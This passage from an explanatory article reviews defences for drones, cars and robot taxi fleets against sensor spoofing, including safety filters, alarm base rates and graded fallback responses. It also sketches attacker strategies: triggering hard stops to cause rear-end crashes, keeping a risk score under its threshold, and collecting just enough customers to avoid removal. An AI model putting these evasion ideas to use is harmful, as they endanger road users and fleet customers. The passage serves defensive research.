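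A marker every 14 seconds would let the drone miss one. But someone could cover all the markers, so the drone also needs a rule for when time runs out. It would have to land rather than hover, because a drone that holds its position by GPS drifts with the false position. If landing takes 10 seconds, it should begin no later than 18 seconds after the drone last saw a marker.

### Commands that are safe for every plausible state

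So far, the drone has followed its best estimate and relied on the margin. It could instead choose commands that would be safe wherever it might be. A safety filter does this by checking each command before it reaches the motors and replacing an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. (It is separate from the Kalman filter, which produces the estimate.)

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the vehicle is from the edge of the safe region. The filter enforces the rule

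next margin ≥ (1 − γ) × present margin

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, a drone 10 metres from a wall may move at most 2 metres closer in the next step, then 1.6 metres, and so on, so it never reaches the wall. If the readings are also consistent with being 4 metres from the wall, the drone may move only 0.8 metres closer. If it was really 10 metres away, it loses 60% of its permitted speed.

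*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find all the states that the readings allow. If at most three of eight sensors give false readings, at least five give true ones, so the computer takes each of the 56 groups of five sensors and looks for a state that matches all their readings. The safety filter can then choose a command that is safe for every state on the list, if one exists, without knowing which state is the true one.

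The simulated vehicle had two sensors for each of its two position coordinates and two speeds. The attacker falsified three sensors to show a consistent but false movement. The computer found four possible starting states and could not determine which was true, but the filter kept both the true path and the false one inside the permitted square. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) addresses the amount of computation needed to check every group in larger systems, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems.

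Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, added an allowance for sensor noise and flew a real drone inside a virtual fence 6 metres square. An ordinary safety filter, which uses sensor readings unchecked, let the drone leave the square when the attacker froze a position reading, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 metres. With the new filter, the drone returned to the square and continued its route, although it kept further from one side under the shift attack. Some loss of space is unavoidable under that attack, because when either of two readings 1.5 metres apart could be true, the filter has to keep both positions inside the fence, which leaves 4.5 of the 6 metres.

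The attacks in this test were simple. The researchers made them in software by copying one set of position estimates and altering the copy, whereas two real sets of sensors would also disagree because of noise. The guarantee holds only while a safe command exists, and Tan, Sundar and colleagues say this is hard to verify in general. There might be no safe command if, for example, a fast-moving vehicle needed to brake to the left in one plausible state and to the right in another. When their filter found no safe command, it ordered the drone to stop moving.

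### Safety filters for cameras and lidar

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) applies the same idea to a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. At each step, a verification program calculates the range of positions the network could report if an attacker had changed every pixel by up to a set amount. A filter adds the network's normal error to this range, then accepts a steering command only if it is safe for the whole range. In a simulation, the filter kept the aircraft on the runway during an attack that steered an unprotected aircraft off it. The calculation took 0.032 seconds of each 0.1-second step.

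The bound is proven, but only under strict conditions. The proof covers one control input, the steering angle, and requires a single steering direction to be safe for every possible state near the edge. The attack must also stay within the pixel limit, so a sticker could fall outside the guarantee. The images were only 8 by 16 pixels, and the work needed to prepare the safety calculation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the aircraft.

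*Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for a drone with lidar. The system uses a stored map to calculate the scan the lidar should produce at each estimated position. It discards estimates that do not match the real scan and ignores any sector of the scan that appears false. It then chooses a command that is safe, with a stated probability, for the remaining estimates. The method assumes that an attacker can falsify no more than about 8 degrees of the scan. That limit may suit the laser attacks the method was designed for, but a mirror 60 centimetres wide, seen face on, covers more than 8 degrees at any distance under 4.3 metres.

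Ordinary safety filters vary in how well they handle bad data. In preliminary tests on a simulated humanoid robot, *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) found that even low sensor noise sharply increased collisions for one of five filters, while collisions stayed relatively stable for two others. When the researchers delayed the sensor data instead, collision counts were more similar across the five. A filter's performance with accurate data is therefore a poor guide to its performance under attack.

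### Why most alarms are false

Suppose attackers strike 1 trip in 10,000, and the detector catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of other trips. Over a million trips, it will catch 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| False alarms ten times rarer | 50% |
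| Attacks on 1 trip in 100 | 91% |
| Attacker who evades the detector 90% of the time | 1% |
| Independent second check that confirms 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones | 90% |

The vehicle should respond much more strongly to the same alarm in a region with frequent spoofing than elsewhere. The second check in the table rejects a tenth of the true alarms, so the vehicle should not simply return to normal when that check rejects an alarm.

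### Matching the response to the alarm

The best response depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and how much harm the response can do. The table gives invented crash probabilities for a car after an alarm.

| Response | Crash if the alarm is true | Crash if it is false | Average when 9% are true | Average when 91% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10% | 0 | 0.90% | 9.1% |
| Slow down and check again | 1% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.91% |
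| Stop hard | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

Slowing down after an alarm is best when most alarms are false, and stopping is best otherwise. But slowing down can be risky if the vehicle depends on landmarks, because it takes longer to reach each one. A drone whose markers are 300 metres apart passes one every 25 seconds at 12 metres per second, but every 30 seconds at 10 metres per second, which exceeds the 28-second limit.

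Dropping a suspect sensor removes the attacker's influence only if the system drops the right one. Apollo's positioning software, for example, dropped the genuine lidar positions. Even after dropping the right sensor, the system has to recalculate the bound, because the remaining sensors may be less accurate or share a weakness.

A human operator can help if they have information that the attacker has not falsified. The yacht's captain in 2013 had none. An operator also needs time. If the drone's operator takes 8 seconds to decide and landing takes 10, the drone has to alert them within 10 seconds of the last marker.

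### Attacks aimed at the fallback

An attacker can also trigger a response deliberately. A false obstacle that makes a car brake hard can cause a rear-end collision, and blocking the drone's markers can ground a whole fleet. The 0.2% crash probability for a hard stop is an average over ordinary traffic, but an attacker can wait until another vehicle is following closely.

Suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second with a 15-metre gap. The front car brakes for a false obstacle at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 14 metres. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and needs 41 metres to stop. Only 29 metres are available, so the cars collide. If the front car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it takes 37.5 metres to stop and the driver behind has enough room. But at that braking rate, the front car would hit a real obstacle 20 metres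 away at about 10 metres per second.

Requiring two sensors to agree before a hard stop has a similar drawback. An attacker must then deceive both sensors to fake an obstacle, but only one to hide a real obstacle. If either sensor can trigger the stop, the reverse is true. With three independent sensors and a majority vote, the attacker must deceive two for either attack. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a planner that distinguishes what an opponent can actually change from what it can only misreport, which might help a vehicle decide whether to respond to an apparent change.

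An attacker might also disable a fallback. Tan, Sundar and colleagues cite work by Arnström and Teixeira on hidden sensor attacks that deactivate safety filters. The assessor should therefore test the fallback with the same false data used to test the rest of the system.

To include the fallback in the assessment, the assessor can calculate

harm from an attack = probability of no alarm × harm from the undetected error + probability of an alarm × harm from the response

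and search for the attack with the highest total. "Alarm" here includes anything that triggers a fallback, such as a false obstacle that the car accepts as real. Integrity risk covers only the first term, so a system can have an excellent integrity risk and still be easy to harm.

In the earlier example, attacks occurred during 1 hour in 10,000 and the worst one caused harm a tenth of the time, for a total of 11 harmful events per million hours. If an attacker can always force a hard stop and picks moments when it causes a crash a fifth of the time, the total rises to 21. To reduce this figure, the operator would have to make the stop itself safer, since making the detector more sensitive would not help.

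### Blending in safety actions as estimated risk rises

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe RAIL, a driving system that responds gradually instead of switching to a full stop. It rates three warning signs from 0 to 1: a difference between the planned and actual curve of the car's path, a short time to collision, and unusual lidar data. It combines them into a risk score:

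score = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × path) × (1 − 0.4 × collision) × (1 − 0.3 × lidar)

With ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.45. It is not the probability of an attack, since even three ratings of 1 give only 0.71. Above 0.3, the system selects a safety action, such as a speed cap or extra braking, and mixes it with the normal command:

final command = (1 − α) × normal command + α × safety action

The share α grows with the risk. If the normal command is to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the safety action is to brake at 3, and α is 0.5, the car brakes at 1. A person can take over at any time, and the system learns from those interventions which safety action to use.

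Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in a driving simulator against two attacks, each lasting 5 seconds and repeating every 30 seconds. One added a false object to the lidar data, 4 metres ahead of the vehicle. The other altered the steering or acceleration commands rather than sensor data. The table compares RAIL with HAIM-DRL, an earlier system that also learns from a human.

| | Phantom: HAIM-DRL | Phantom: RAIL | Altered commands: HAIM-DRL | Altered commands: RAIL |
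|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal safely | 77% | 80% | 62% | 68% |
| Human took over | 17% | 3% | 74% | 37% |
| Attack caused a crash or road departure | 20% | 11% | 65% | 34% |

Without an attack, both systems reached the goal in 85% of runs. The figures for altered commands need caution because HAIM-DRL's success and crash rates add up to 127%, even though a run cannot both reach the goal safely and end in a crash. Some runs may have ended before an attack began.

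The results also do not show how well RAIL resists an attack on its fallback. A phantom can raise the collision rating and make the car brake unnecessarily, but the test counted an attack as successful only if the car crashed or left the road. Too much caution worsens driving performance even without an attack. When Wasif and colleagues removed a training penalty for using the safety actions, the average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and the success rate from 85% to 74%.

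RAIL's advantage is therefore an experimental result against two attacks on a fixed schedule, and it sets no upper limit on harm. An attacker who knew the score could try to keep it below 0.3 or raise it at a chosen moment. Wasif and colleagues leave formal safety limits and stronger attacks to future work.

### Removing untrustworthy robots from a team

A fleet can also receive false positions from its own members. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated robot taxis in San Francisco using real taxi demand records. Compromised robots falsely reported that they were near waiting customers, were assigned to them and never picked them up. These robots coordinated their reports, had information on how the planner assigned trips, and could limit how far each false position was from the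 true one to make it harder to detect. Without a defence, one compromised robot among 35 honest ones made delays and cancellations keep growing.

The defence classes each robot as cooperative, suspect or adversarial. One test checks for signs of false positions over 67 minutes, and the other records whether the robot collects its customers. Strong evidence from either test permanently removes a robot, while suspects keep working. The position test was quicker to find robots that reported positions far from their true ones, and the behaviour test eventually found those whose false positions were close to the truth. Using both tests left the fewest compromised robots in service and wrongly removed few honest ones.

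Removing the compromised robots did not undo the damage they had already done. The researchers also tested a planner that simulates the effects of each assignment several minutes ahead. Until the compromised robots were removed, its forecasts wrongly included customers being collected by those robots. With 35 honest robots, the planner could remain unstable even after the removals when it used a 10-minute forecast, but it recovered with a 20-minute forecast. With 49 honest robots, one compromised robot and a 30-minute forecast, it did better than a simpler planner with the same defence.

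These gains are also empirical. Francos and colleagues state that they have no general result for detection time or stability. They did not test robots that serve some customers to protect their reputation, and the published settings suggest that this could work. A robot's behaviour score starts at 0.5 and must fall to 0.1 before the system removes the robot. A robot that never collects anyone must fail at least 16 customers to reach that level. One that collects every fifth customer would stay just above that level indefinitely, although the position test might still detect the robot.

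The position test also needs an independent source for each robot's location, and the simulation used the true location. In a real fleet, an outsider might falsify an honest robot's GPS so that the system permanently removed it. If the fleet had just enough robots to meet demand, that removal could cause it to fail. Francos and colleagues suggest quarantining suspect robots temporarily, giving them fewer assignments or letting them return after further checks. These measures would reduce the damage from a wrong removal, but would also give a compromised robot more chances to do harm.
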